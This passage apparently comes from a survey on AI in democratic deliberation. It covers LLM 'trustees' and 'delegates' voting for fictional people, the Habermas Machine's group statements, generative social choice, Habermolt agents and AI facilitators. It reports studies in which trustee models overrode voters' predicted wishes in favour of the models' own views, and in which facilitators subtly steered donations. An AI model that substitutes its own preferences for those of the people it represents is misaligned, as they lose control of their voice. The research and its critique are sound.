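Political theorists use the word "delegate" in a narrower sense, for a representative who votes as the people they represent would. A trustee votes for what they think is best for those people, even if the people disagree. Edmund Burke defended the trustee's role to the voters of Bristol in 1774, arguing that a representative owed them his judgement as well as his effort.

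Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, gave both roles to four models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and a smaller model from each company. GPT-4o first wrote biographies of 100 fictional Americans. In the delegate role, a model predicted how each of them would vote on a policy. In the trustee role, it scored from 0 to 100 how well a yes and a no would each serve the person in the short and the long term, and then combined the scores:

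value of a vote = α × short-term score + (1 − α) × long-term score.

One of the policies was to increase immigration into the United States. Suppose a builder would vote no because he worries about competition for jobs. A model might score a no vote at 60 for the short term and 50 for the long term, and a yes vote at 40 and 70. As a delegate, it votes no. As a trustee with α = 0.2, its weighted scores are 64 for yes and 52 for no, so it votes yes. With these scores, the trustee votes against the builder's wishes whenever α is below 0.5.

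Across the four models, delegates supported more immigration on behalf of 59% of the fictional voters, while trustees who gave most weight to the long term did so for 92%. When asked for their own view, the models also favoured more immigration. The same pattern appeared across ten policies on which experts disagree (see table).

| Fictional voters | Delegate's vote matches the model's own view | Trustee's vote matches it |
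|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Income below $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income above $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

Republicans and poorer voters had the largest gaps between the votes the trustees cast for them and the votes the same models predicted they would cast. The trustees' votes for Democrats moved slightly away from the model's own vote, so the trustees were not just casting that vote for everyone. But a change of role that mostly affects one party's voters could easily decide an election.

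Fulay and colleagues see a benefit on five issues where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and carbon emissions. Support for restricting emissions rose from 75% under delegates to nearly 100% under trustees. But the models' default view matched the experts' on all five issues. Trustees would have moved towards the experts' view whether they weighed each person's interests carefully or drifted towards their own default view, so the experiment can't show which happened. A fairer test would need issues on which a model's default view is wrong.

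Because the voters are fictional, nobody can check whether the delegates predicted their votes correctly or ask the voters whether they would accept a trustee's reasons. Some real people might accept such reasons. For example, someone who never has time to read about water fluoridation might want a representative that has read about it, but still want it to follow their instructions on abortion.

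### Standing in for someone in a discussion

A delegate in a discussion has to write something that other participants, or a mediator, will respond to. Jarrett and colleagues tested their idea of judging representatives by outcomes on a process with four steps:

1. Three to five people in the United Kingdom each write an opinion on a political question, such as whether to introduce a universal basic income.
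2. An AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, drafts a statement that it expects them to support.
3. Each person writes a critique of the draft.
4. The mediator revises the statement in light of the critiques.

The agents replaced people only in the third step. Jarrett and colleagues trained two language models, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, on critiques by 1,828 people. They tested the models on 462 other people, who had discussed different questions. Before writing a critique, an agent received the person's own opinion on the same question.

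In one discussion of a wealth tax, a participant had agreed with the draft but warned that too severe a tax would drive rich people out of the country. The larger trained agent made both points. The smaller one agreed with the draft and praised its nuance but left out the warning. Without the extra training, both models argued against the tax, which was not the participant's view.

Jarrett and colleagues then had the mediator revise each statement twice, once with the real critiques and once with the agents'. A separate model estimated how strongly each participant would agree with each version. The estimated agreement fell significantly with untrained agents, but little or not at all with trained ones, even when they replaced the whole group.

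A second check, in which a larger LLM compared the statements, shows how much the agents' scores depend on the procedure. Even the worst agent scored only 13% below the best possible result when an agent replaced one randomly chosen person, but it scored 30% below when agents replaced everyone. Jarrett and colleagues think the loss is smaller with one replacement because the mediator tends to disregard critiques that differ from the rest. By their definition, an agent represents its principal perfectly if neither its critique nor the principal's own would have any effect. Submitting no critique would also count as perfect representation in such cases, so comparing the agents with no critique at all would show how much of their success comes from them.

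The agents also started with the most important information, since each person had just written down their opinion. A delegate for someone who is absent would first have to work out what that person thinks. No participants read the revised statements that the agents had influenced, so their agreement with those statements is a model's estimate. Jarrett and colleagues say that the strongest basis for claiming to represent people is those people's endorsement. They intend their agents for simulations, not as replacements for people in real decisions.

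When agents respond to one another over several rounds, they may also agree too easily. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) built agents from real participants who had discussed a logic puzzle in groups. Two DeepSeek models reached full agreement in 86% and 96% of the groups. Only 24% of the human groups did, or 52% counting only members who had submitted an answer. A logic puzzle has a correct answer, so disagreement over political values may last longer.

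### Habermolt: deliberating for absent users

*Habermolt* describes a public website where agents take part in deliberations while their users are away. By May 2026, it had 159 agents, which had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 deliberations. An agent works as follows:

1. It interviews its user and writes what it learns into a "memory", a text that the user can read and edit.
2. At intervals that the user sets, it looks through the open deliberations and joins those for which it thinks its memory is sufficient.
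3. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf. It can also propose a statement for the whole group to adopt.
4. It ranks all the proposed statements. A voting rule called the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs, picks the current winner.

Users can also send their agent to a particular deliberation, and the agent first interviews them on that subject. Some people connected agents that they ran themselves with the OpenClaw software.

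The researchers checked whether agents in the same deliberation wrote different things, using a similarity score computed with a language model, where 1 means the model detects no difference in meaning between two texts. They did not directly measure how closely an agent's opinions matched its user's.

| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity | Number of opinions |
|---|---|---|
| From memory, without consulting the user | 0.745 | 766 |
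| By an agent running outside the platform | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the subject | 0.649 | 33 |

In the worst deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same four words, "Technical safety governance is", although all but one of the agents had a substantial memory of their user. Agents with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions. The researchers suspect that opinions reflect the model's own view of a subject when the agent's memory does not settle the matter. If so, this is the drift towards the average in Chen and colleagues' model.

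The evidence is suggestive but rests on only 33 interview-based opinions. People who complete an interview on a subject may hold stronger or more unusual views than people who let their agent decide whether to join. Opinions can also be similar because the users actually agree. Distinctive opinions could still be wrong, as the random ballots in Zurich were.

Asking the users would be more direct. The questionnaire for *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) has separate questions on whether the agent represented the person's opinions accurately and whether it said things the person would not say. An agent could do well on the first question and badly on the second if, for example, it stated its user's position correctly but invented a reason for it.

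### Choosing a statement, and correcting an agent

Habermolt's researchers also compared ten ways of producing a group's statement, using two AI judges and ten deliberations. They conclude that the platform's own method produces the most representative statements, but that these tend to be vague. The most concrete statements came from a single LLM that had read all the opinions and was told to be specific. The judges disagreed sharply about whether those statements represented the group. One judge preferred the specific statement to a plain LLM summary for 26% of agents, and the other for 87%. Both judges relied on the agents' memories and opinions, so a statement could score well by repeating an agent's misunderstanding of its user.

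The platform relies on users to catch such errors. They can edit anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them the recent contribution that an AI judge considers most likely to misrepresent them. Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the platform revised an opinion. The other 83 weren't necessarily satisfied, since they may not have read what their agents wrote. Similarly, investors who ignored Vanguard's offer may still have disliked how their fund voted.

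When someone corrects their agent, the correction doesn't show whether the agent misrepresented them or they have changed their mind. It usually updates the agent's memory, which affects its future opinions but not those it has already given in similar deliberations. The user has to find and fix those one by one, which uses up some of the time the agent was meant to save and takes longer the more deliberations it has joined.

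## Group statements written by AI

Unlike a delegate, which writes for one absent person, an AI mediator works with people who take part themselves. It writes a group statement, a short text meant to express a position that the group's members can endorse. The mediator in Jarrett and colleagues' experiment was Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who argued that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) trained and tested the machine with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

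Although the machine writes for a group, it relies on predictions about individuals. It works as follows:

1. About five people receive a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each has five minutes to write an opinion in private. The average opinion is 65 words long.
2. An LLM drafts 16 group statements from the opinions. It is a version of DeepMind's Chinchilla that the researchers trained further on statements that earlier participants had rated highly.
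3. A smaller reward model takes one person's opinion at a time and predicts how that person would rank the 16 drafts.
4. The Schulze method, the voting rule that Habermolt also uses, combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
5. The machine repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners. The participants rank these themselves, and the same voting rule picks the group's initial statement.
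6. Each person writes a critique of that statement. The machine uses the critiques to produce revised statements, and the participants rank those too.
7. The participants choose between the best initial statement and the best revised one.

One question takes about 15 minutes. The participants never talk to each other.

### Working through a vote

Suppose there are three drafts on the voting age. A would lower it to 16, B would keep it at 18, and C would lower it for local elections only. The reward model predicts these rankings for a group of five:

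| Number of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | C | B |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 1 | C | A | B |

The Schulze method compares the drafts in pairs. C beats both A and B by three votes to two, so it wins, although only one person ranks it first. If everyone had voted only for their favourite, A and B would have tied for first.

Sometimes no draft beats all the others. In a group of seven, suppose three people rank the drafts A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B by 5–2, B beats C by 5–2, and C beats A by 4–3. The Schulze method resolves such a cycle by comparing chains of victories. A chain's strength is the number of votes for the winner in its narrowest victory. The chain from A through B to C has a strength of 5, while C's direct victory over A has a strength of 4, so A ranks above C. A's direct victory over B has a strength of 5,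 while B's only chain to A, through C, has a strength of 4, so A also ranks above B and wins.

The method also prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, which matters when one model has written all 16.

A small error in the predictions can change the winner. In the group of five, suppose the reward model predicts B, A, C for one of B's supporters, whose actual ranking is B, C, A. Now A beats both B and C by 3–2, so the machine returns A, the draft that this person likes least.

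### How accurate are the predicted rankings?

The main text of Tessler and colleagues' article gives no figure for how often the reward model ranked statements correctly, so the evidence of its accuracy is indirect. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a later assessment, reports that the simulated vote contributed more than any other part of the system to how highly people endorsed its statements. It also reports that the small reward model outperformed a much larger general-purpose LLM, mainly because the researchers had trained the small model on people's rankings for this task.

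Results from an earlier version suggest a smaller role for the predictions. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) compared picking the best of 16 drafts with returning a single draft. Picking the best raised people's agreement, but by less than a third as much as training the drafting model did (0.12 against 0.40 on the same statistical scale). The two systems differ, so both findings may be right.

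Bakker and colleagues also tested whether the statements depended on who was in the group. Without telling participants, they left one or two members' opinions out of the model's input. The people left out agreed with the resulting statements 0.47 points less on a seven-point scale, but rated the writing about equally good. So the model was using people's opinions, not just writing well. The gap understates how much it used them, because someone left out may still like a statement based on similar views.

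Inconsistent ratings limit how accurate any reward model can be. Bakker and colleagues showed people every statement twice in the same session and discarded the ratings of anyone who was too inconsistent. This removed 31% of the participants in the evaluations, though a mediator in real use would have to serve those people too.

### Comparison with human mediators

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators were trained to write group statements and received a bonus for each statement that the group preferred to the machine's. The bonuses could total about half their base pay. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%.

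This is a modest lead over amateurs and does not show that the machine would beat professional mediators. The comparison also left out the critiques, which might have helped the human mediators as well. The machine's statements were longer (126 words against 105), and longer statements tended to get better ratings, but people still endorsed the machine's statements more after the researchers adjusted for length. The machine wrote each statement in seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes.

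Another 155 people, who had not been in the groups, judged the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The article's abstract nevertheless reports greater "perceived fairness" for the machine, which may refer to the judges' view that its statements were less likely to express the writer's own opinion.

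The critiques improved the statements. Across three sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64–68% of the time. People might like a text better because they worked on it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques. Participants then compared statements from a version of the machine that was given the critiques with statements from one that was not, and still ranked the statements that drew on the critiques higher.

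### Changes in people's opinions

Participants also said how far they agreed with a position on each question, such as "taxes are too high", before and after the process. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement within a group as

group agreement = the difference between the percentage who agree and the percentage who disagree.

A group of five that splits three to two scores 20, and one that splits four to one scores 60, so one person switching to the majority adds 40 points. The average score rose by about eight points, equivalent to about one such switch in every five groups. In one of the three sets, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%.

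In a comparison experiment, 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without any group statement, and their agreement did not change, so seeing other people's views was not enough to bring them closer. Because these people could not reply to one another, the experiment does not show that the machine does better than a conversation. Views also converged in the rounds where a human mediator's statement had beaten the machine's, which suggests that any good group statement can bring people closer.

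The convergence makes it harder to judge how well the statements represent participants' views. A statement that people endorse at the end may fit their new views better than their original ones. However, participants said their view had not changed in 60% of rounds and had moved closer to the group's in 30%.

### How much weight minorities get

To check whether the statements favoured the majority, Tessler and colleagues used a language model to place every opinion and statement on a line from full disagreement to full agreement with the position. They then estimated the minority's weight w in

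position of the statement = w × position of the minority + (1 − w) × position of the majority.

Minorities made up 29% of the group on average, and their weight was 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. On a scale where the minority's position is 0 and the majority's is 100, the initial statements were at 71 and the revised ones at 64. The minority's weight probably rose because the initial statements suited the majority, so the minority had more to criticise.

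The revised texts gave minorities extra weight, but people's opinions moved toward the majority more often. The majority grew in 29–32% of rounds and the minority in 20–26%. The measure of position is also rough, since it explains only 41% of the variation in how strongly people said they agreed.

### The citizens' assembly

Most participants had signed up through an online recruitment platform, so Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to match the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. This "virtual citizens' assembly" met online for an hour a week over three weeks. People endorsed the statements about as strongly as before, and agreement within groups rose by a similar amount. Unlike a normal citizens' assembly, it had no expert testimony. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the Habermas Machine does not inform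 its participants.

Every group discussed the same nine questions, so the researchers could see whether separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change.

The cause of these shifts matters because the one on asylum turned a minority into a majority. Tessler and colleagues tested whether a slant in the machine's statements explained such shifts and found no significant relationship. This is somewhat reassuring, but the test covered only about 125 group discussions and measured only which side a statement leaned towards. A statement could lean neither way and still leave out one side's best argument.

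### Several statements instead of one

A single statement has to suit everybody, which is difficult when people want opposite things. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, propose writing a slate of several statements, each for a different part of the group. Their method puts two kinds of query to an LLM:

- A discriminative query asks how highly a particular person would rate a particular statement.
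- A generative query asks for the best possible statement for a set of people S. "Best" means that the r-th highest rating among them is as high as possible.

The number r controls how broad the statement's appeal must be. If r = 1, the statement only has to appeal to one person in S, but if r equals the size of S, it has to appeal even to the person who likes it least.

To represent 100 people with five statements, the method first searches for the statement whose 20th-highest rating is higher than any other statement's. It assigns that statement to the 20 people who would rate it highest and sets them aside. It repeats these steps with the remaining people until everyone has a statement.

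The guarantee is that no fifth of the group with a shared view gets ignored. Formally, a slate of k statements for n people satisfies "balanced justified representation" if there is a way to assign n/k people to each statement (rounding where necessary) such that no group S, statement α and rating θ meet all three of these conditions:

- S contains at least n/k people.
- Everyone in S rates α at θ or higher.
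- Everyone in S rates their own assigned statement below θ.

To prove this, suppose 20 people did meet the conditions. When the method set aside the first of them, all 20 were still available, so the LLM could have returned α, which has a 20th-highest rating of at least θ. It must therefore have returned a statement that scores at least as well, and the 20 people who got that statement all rate it at θ or higher. They include the person just set aside, which contradicts the third condition.

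The guarantee is met even if only one of the 20 receives a statement that they rate at θ, so it is weaker than it may sound. It also assumes that the LLM answers both kinds of query perfectly.

### Predicted and real ratings

Fish and colleagues checked the first query with 100 US residents. Each had written at length about abortion and rated how well five example statements captured their view, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). GPT-4o received a person's answers and their ratings of four of the statements, with explanations, and predicted the fifth rating.

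The average error was 0.93 points, or an accuracy of about 85% by the measure that Peng and colleagues use for digital twins. When two real ratings differed, GPT-4o put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. The figure was 87.4% for one person's ratings of two statements and 83.3% for two people's ratings of the same statement, so the model could often predict which person would like a statement more.

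The 87.4% figure is the closest guide to how well the Habermas Machine can order statements for one person. But the machine's task is probably harder. Fish and colleagues' participants spent a median of 26 minutes on their answers, while the machine gets only a paragraph from each person. The five abortion statements also took clearly different positions, whereas 16 drafts based on the same opinions may differ only slightly. Even at 87.4% accuracy, a ranking of 16 drafts would have about 15 of its 120 pairs in the wrong order.

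The second query is harder to check, since nobody can list every possible statement to find the best one. GPT-4o was poor at identifying people who might agree with each other. Fish and colleagues therefore had a separate program group people by their views, and used GPT-4o only to write a statement for each group. They generated several candidates each time and kept the one with the best predicted ratings.

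### The abortion slate

Of the five statements in the slate, three favoured abortion rights and one opposed them. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 US residents then rated the statements. Fish and colleagues assigned 20 people to each statement in the way that gave the highest average rating. For comparison, they did the same with five statements that GPT-4o had written from a single prompt containing everyone's answers.

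| Rating of the assigned statement | Fish and colleagues' slate | Slate from a single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "Exceptionally" | 54 people | 50 people |
| "Excellently" | 30 people | 28 people |
| Worse than "well" | 1 person | 3 people |
| Average, from 0 to 6 | 5.31 | 5.15 |

The slate placed 84 people in the top two categories, which is strong evidence that five statements can cover most opinions on abortion but weaker evidence for the method, because the single prompt placed 78 there. The people in the new sample had not written any of the original answers, so the experiment tested whether the slate fitted the population, not whether it represented those who had.

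Fish and colleagues also looked for groups with a legitimate complaint about the slate they were given. They took each statement from one slate and counted how many people would all have rated it above some level that their assigned statement on the other slate failed to reach. The largest such group had five members for the researchers' own slate and nine for the single-prompt slate, and a violation requires 20. But they could only test the statements they had, while the guarantee covers every statement that anyone could write.

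### PROSE: a word limit and imperfect predictions

*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) addresses two shortcomings of this method. The method sets the number of statements in advance, and its guarantee fails if the LLM makes mistakes.

Their system, PROSE (Proportional Slate Engine), writes a slate of statements within a total word limit and works out how many to include. Each person controls an equal share of the words, so larger groups get more space. If 90% of people hold one opinion and 10% hold the opposite one, the first opinion should fill 90% of the slate. A weaker rule would accept one short statement for each side, which could make the two opinions look equally common.

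The new guarantee weakens gradually as the LLM's errors grow. Suppose every predicted rating is within β points of the real one. Suppose also that the LLM's statements attract at least a fraction γ of the supporters that the best statement would, at a rating up to δ points lower, and that the LLM effectively uses only a fraction μ of the words available. The guarantee then protects groups that are at least

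1 ÷ (γ × μ)

times the normal size, and only against assigned statements that fall more than

2β + δ

points short of what the group could have had. With β = 1, δ = 0 and both fractions at 0.8, a group must be 56% larger than normal, and its members can be up to two points worse off without breaking the guarantee.

In practice β could be much larger than Fish and colleagues' 0.93, which was an average, because β is the worst error for any person and any statement. PROSE uses ratings from 1 to 6, so a single prediction that is off by 2.5 points makes 2β as large as the whole range, and the guarantee then rules out nothing. In simulations with artificial preferences, though, the method did considerably better than its guarantee.

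Boehmer and colleagues tested PROSE on four collections of text. Three contained 80 patients' reviews of a drug, and one contained suggestions by 41 residents for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. The table shows the average estimated rating people would give their assigned statement, for PROSE and two of the four alternatives.

| Texts | PROSE | One prompt with everyone's text | One prompt without it |
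|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control, all ratings equally common | 3.42 | 2.76 | 2.58 |
| Birth control, mainly extreme and middling ratings | 3.87 | 3.10 | 2.77 |
| Obesity drug | 3.39 | 2.75 | 3.15 |
| Bowling Green | 3.54 | 3.06 | 2.54 |

PROSE had a higher average than the alternative in all 16 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 14. The last column is like an empty persona, because GPT-4o was given only the topic and none of people's opinions. For the obesity drug, the statements it wrote this way scored close to PROSE's and higher than those written with all the reviews in one prompt.

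GPT-4o estimated the ratings of these statements, and no patient or resident rated any of them. The prompt it used differs from the one PROSE uses to choose statements. Boehmer and colleagues report that the two prompts' estimates correlate only weakly, which they take as a sign that the evaluation is independent of PROSE. But both prompts are meant to predict the same people's opinions. If both did this well, their estimates would correlate strongly, so at least one prompt must be a poor guide to what people want.

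### Is consensus the right aim?

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes an objection by Volpe, who argues that Habermas's theory does not support a machine that optimises for consensus. On Volpe's reading, Habermas treats consensus as a precondition for the kind of discourse that should guide deliberation, not as the goal of deliberation. People may deliberate to understand a disagreement or to test their reasons, and a process that rewards agreement could cut this short.

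Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement need not express a single view. People may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. In a 2026 assessment, Tessler and colleagues add that a statement of the form "we agree on X but disagree on Y" could set the agenda for a later discussion.

I think this answers the objection to the format but not the objection to the training. The reward model predicts how much each person will agree with a text, and saying less is one easy way to win agreement. Outside judges found the machine's statements informative in groups of five, but the 2026 assessment acknowledges that the same approach might produce short, bland statements in large groups. The group statements on Habermolt already tended to be vague. A slate reduces the pressure to be vague, since opponents and supporters of abortion do not have to endorse the same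 text, but it leaves the disagreement for someone else to settle.

### Endorsing a text and agreeing on a decision

An example from Bakker and colleagues shows how a statement can gloss over a disagreement. They asked three people whether to lower the speed limit on roads. One said yes, because slower driving reduces pollution and deaths. The other two were broadly happy with the current limits. The model's statement described the current limits as appropriate and called for stricter enforcement and more education about the effects of driving too fast, such as pollution. It included the first person's concern about pollution but left out their support for a lower limit.

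Someone could reasonably endorse that statement and still vote to lower the limit. In Tessler and colleagues' experiments, participants said in 67% of rounds that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original text. They reported no change of view in 60% of rounds, so in at least 27% they must have preferred the group's text while reporting no change of view. They may have found it better written, or agreed with everything in it and not missed what it left out.

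In the 2026 assessment, Tessler and colleagues describe the statements as proposals rather than decisions. They say people can criticise, revise or reject the statements, which might come before a vote or a negotiation. Bakker and colleagues warn that somebody could present a statement as the group's unanimous view and use it to justify an action that the minority opposes. A separate vote on the action would guard against this.

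### Who chooses what to optimise?

Palomo Hernández objects that every part of an AI system that writes group statements, including the training data, the target and the rule for combining preferences, contains a view of what deliberation is for. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also describes this argument. Oleart and Palomo Hernández add that treating disagreement as a technical problem can take the politics out of it.

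Bakker and colleagues' system makes one of these choices visible. It predicts a score uᵢ for how much each of n people would agree with a draft, and combines the scores as

W = [(1/n) × Σ uᵢ^(1 − α)]^(1/(1 − α)).

With α = 0, W is the average score. As α grows, the people who like the draft least count for more, until only the lowest score matters. Suppose four people would score one draft 7, 7, 7 and 1, and another 5, 5, 5 and 5. The first draft has the higher average (5.5 against 5), but the second has the higher lowest score (5 against 1).

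However, Bakker and colleagues found that changing α made no reliable difference to either the average or the lowest agreement. They suggest that statements chosen by the average already took minority views into account. The reward model may also have been too inaccurate to distinguish the two kinds of draft. Either way, changing the formula would not have given a dissatisfied minority a better statement in that experiment.

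Tessler and colleagues switched from scores to rankings partly because people can sway an average by exaggerating. They answer the worry about designers by pointing out that the voting rule is explicit, so a community could inspect it and replace it with one that gives minorities more weight. But nobody can inspect the drafting model or the reward model in the same way.

Fish and colleagues also suggest a check that does not rely on the LLM. After the method produces a slate, participants would vote on its statements and on the ones they wrote themselves. The group would adopt the slate only if no participant's own statement showed a violation of the guarantee. With 100 people and a slate of five statements, 20 dissatisfied people who agreed on an alternative could block it.

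### What would have to change for public use

Some of the critics' concerns go beyond the text of the statements. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human and relational side of democratic participation. Tessler and colleagues agree that people who never meet have less chance to build trust and empathy, and that a policy may need that trust to work. AI facilitators in live discussions keep people talking to each other. But participants may be more honest when nobody else knows which opinion is theirs.

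Tessler and colleagues (2026) say the machine's fairness depends on the reward model being equally accurate for everyone. The model may predict the wrong preferences for people who explain themselves badly or write in non-standard English. Everyone has an equal vote in the simulated election, but these people's votes may go to the wrong statement. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing people their predicted rankings and letting them correct mistakes. The corrections would also provide the missing accuracy figures.

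Another problem is that people might misstate their views if a real policy were at stake. Participants had little reason to do so in the experiments, which had no political consequences. But the machine infers people's rankings from what they write, so they could exaggerate to it, just as they could to their delegates. The assessment warns that people might learn to manipulate it through repeated use, even without understanding how it works.

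The machine also needs to work for groups larger than five. Modern LLMs can take in a thousand opinions at once, but nobody could easily check whether the resulting statement reflected them. Participants' reading and writing time is another limit, which *Habermolt* tries to remove with AI delegates.

Tessler and colleagues propose working in stages so that people can check the statements at each one. A thousand residents could form 100 virtual tables of ten, each with its own statement. The machine would then look for common ground among ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten clusters. People would need to check the statements because a view held by one resident in ten would have about one supporter at each table. If the tables' statements left it out, the opinion of a hundred people would disappear at the first stage.

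## Group discussion with AI compared with discussion among people

People who use the Habermas Machine never talk to each other. When people do talk, an AI can facilitate by keeping the discussion moving without taking sides. An AI can also discuss the issues with each person separately, or AI agents can replace the people in the discussion. Researchers have tried all of these approaches, and how good a discussion looked or felt often did not reliably predict its effect on people's views and decisions.

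### Splitting a donation

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, asked groups of three to divide real money, $7,200 in all, among nine charities. Each group played three rounds, with three of the charities in each:

1. Each person privately divided the round's budget among the three charities.
2. The group discussed the split by text for up to five minutes.
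3. Each person privately divided the budget again.

Groups whose members agreed more had more influence on the final donation, so everyone had a reason to seek agreement.

In the first experiment, 204 people had a different facilitator in each round: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku or GPT-5 mini, all with the same short prompt. The second experiment, with 675 people, used only Gemini. In one round it summarised what people had said. In another it watched for problems, such as a silent member or a hasty agreement, and stepped in with a question. The remaining round had no facilitator. The table shows the results of the second experiment.

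| | No facilitator | Summariser | Questioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rise in agreement (0–100 scale) | 7.1 | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Share for the Global Fund for Women, compared with no facilitator | | −3.8 points | −5.5 points |
| Messages from the three people | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality (variance in messages per person) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (1–5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

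Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement. They had little room to do so, because average agreement in groups without a facilitator had already reached 96 out of 100 by the end.

But the facilitators seemed to affect where the money went. On average a charity gets a third of a round's budget, so a loss of 5.5 percentage points is about a sixth of a typical share. Parisi and colleagues call this effect "algorithmic steering" and think it happened because the facilitators kept repeating the splits people had proposed, which made unusual proposals seem more established than they were.

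One discussion from the first experiment shows how this could work. Two of the charities helped animals and the third housed orphans. One person suggested a split of 40/40/20, and another had chosen 50/50/0 but was happy to change it. Gemini restated both splits, the first person offered to go up to 50/50, and Gemini then asked whether everyone would accept 50/50/0. Gemini added no opinion, but its question made the most extreme proposal the one the group was asked to accept. The group might have reached that split without Gemini.

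The evidence for steering is weaker than it looks. Parisi and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001 for the Global Fund for Women, but the three members of a group usually finished with nearly the same split. If the test treated members as independent, it in effect counted each group three times. Counting each group once would raise a p-value of 0.001 to about 0.06. The researchers also had not planned the original analysis, and they looked at nine charities.

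It is also unclear whether the facilitators moved groups away from what their members wanted. The comparison groups talked on their own, and a confident member could have steered the result instead.

### Feeling included

Parisi and colleagues report that participants preferred having a facilitator, often saying that it made sure everyone was heard. Inclusion was the second most common reason for favouring either the summariser or the questioner. It came up in 90 comments favouring the summariser, behind the summaries themselves (141), and in 106 favouring the questioner, behind the questions themselves (134).

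The measurements don't support this impression. With a facilitator, people wrote slightly fewer messages, and the messages were spread about as unequally as without one. People also didn't report feeling more heard when asked straight after each round. Those ratings should have been higher if the facilitator had helped in a way that message counts miss, such as getting a quiet person's one suggestion taken seriously.

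The strength of the preference is hard to judge, because someone picking a favourite at random from the three rounds would pick one of the two with a facilitator two times out of three. Many people who preferred no facilitator explained that their group already agreed. People who cared more about the result were less likely to prefer no facilitator (a correlation of −0.32), so facilitators may be more welcome when more is at stake.

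Parisi and colleagues also report that people trusted the process more in the conditions where the facilitator steered the outcome. The evidence for this is weak, because their questionnaire doesn't ask about trust in the process and average satisfaction was 4.5 out of 5 in all three conditions. Still, participants' approval can't rule out steering, because the steering appears only in averages over many groups and nobody in a single group could have noticed it.

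### Chatbot conversations and deliberative polls

To judge whether an AI's influence is good or bad, researchers need something to compare it with. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls, which James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s, as the comparison. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of people answer a survey, read balanced briefing material, discuss the issues in small groups, question competing experts, and then answer the survey again. The change in their answers estimates how public opinion would shift if people had the time and information to think an issue through.

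Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. Of these, 29 were about politics, such as a wealth tax or ranked-choice voting, and 36 were about how chatbots should behave. In a preregistered experiment, 4,088 Americans rated their support, from 0 to 10, for the proposals on one of 12 topics, talked to one of six LLMs, and rated the proposals again. Three quarters of the participants discussed the topic with the LLM, for about ten minutes on average. The rest talked to it about travel. The researchers gave the LLMs almost no instructions because they wanted to measure the LLMs' default influence.

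About 44% of those who discussed the topic said the conversation had changed their views. Individual ratings changed by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 points on the chatbot proposals, though some of that change is the normal variation in people's survey answers from one time to the next.

The average shifts tended to go in the same direction as those in the deliberative polls. The association was significant for both the political proposals (p = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01). It was not significant among people who had talked about travel (p = 0.46 and 0.26), so merely answering the survey twice or chatting with an LLM can't explain it.

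A p-value doesn't measure how strong an association is. If the proposals were independent data points, these p-values would correspond to correlations of about 0.4, and the shift in the deliberative poll would account for less than a fifth of the variation in the shift after talking to an LLM. These estimates are rough because proposals on the same topic are not independent. Random error in both sets of shifts also makes the measured association weaker than the true one.

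The six models did not differ significantly in their influence after the researchers corrected for the number of topics tested. But people liked some models more than others. They found DeepSeek's answers accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower on most of these measures. How much people liked a chatbot was therefore not a good guide to how much it influenced them, and the same was true of facilitators and how much they helped the group.

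### What a shared direction shows

Two processes can move a group's average by the same amount and still do opposite things to its members. Suppose four people rate a wealth tax from 0 to 10:

| | Before | After a deliberative poll | After talking to a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Ben | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Cara | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Dev | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| Average | 5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The average results with the chatbot match those of deliberation exactly, but the chatbot leaves each of the four people with a different view from the one they would have reached by deliberating, and it moves Ana and Dev in the wrong direction.

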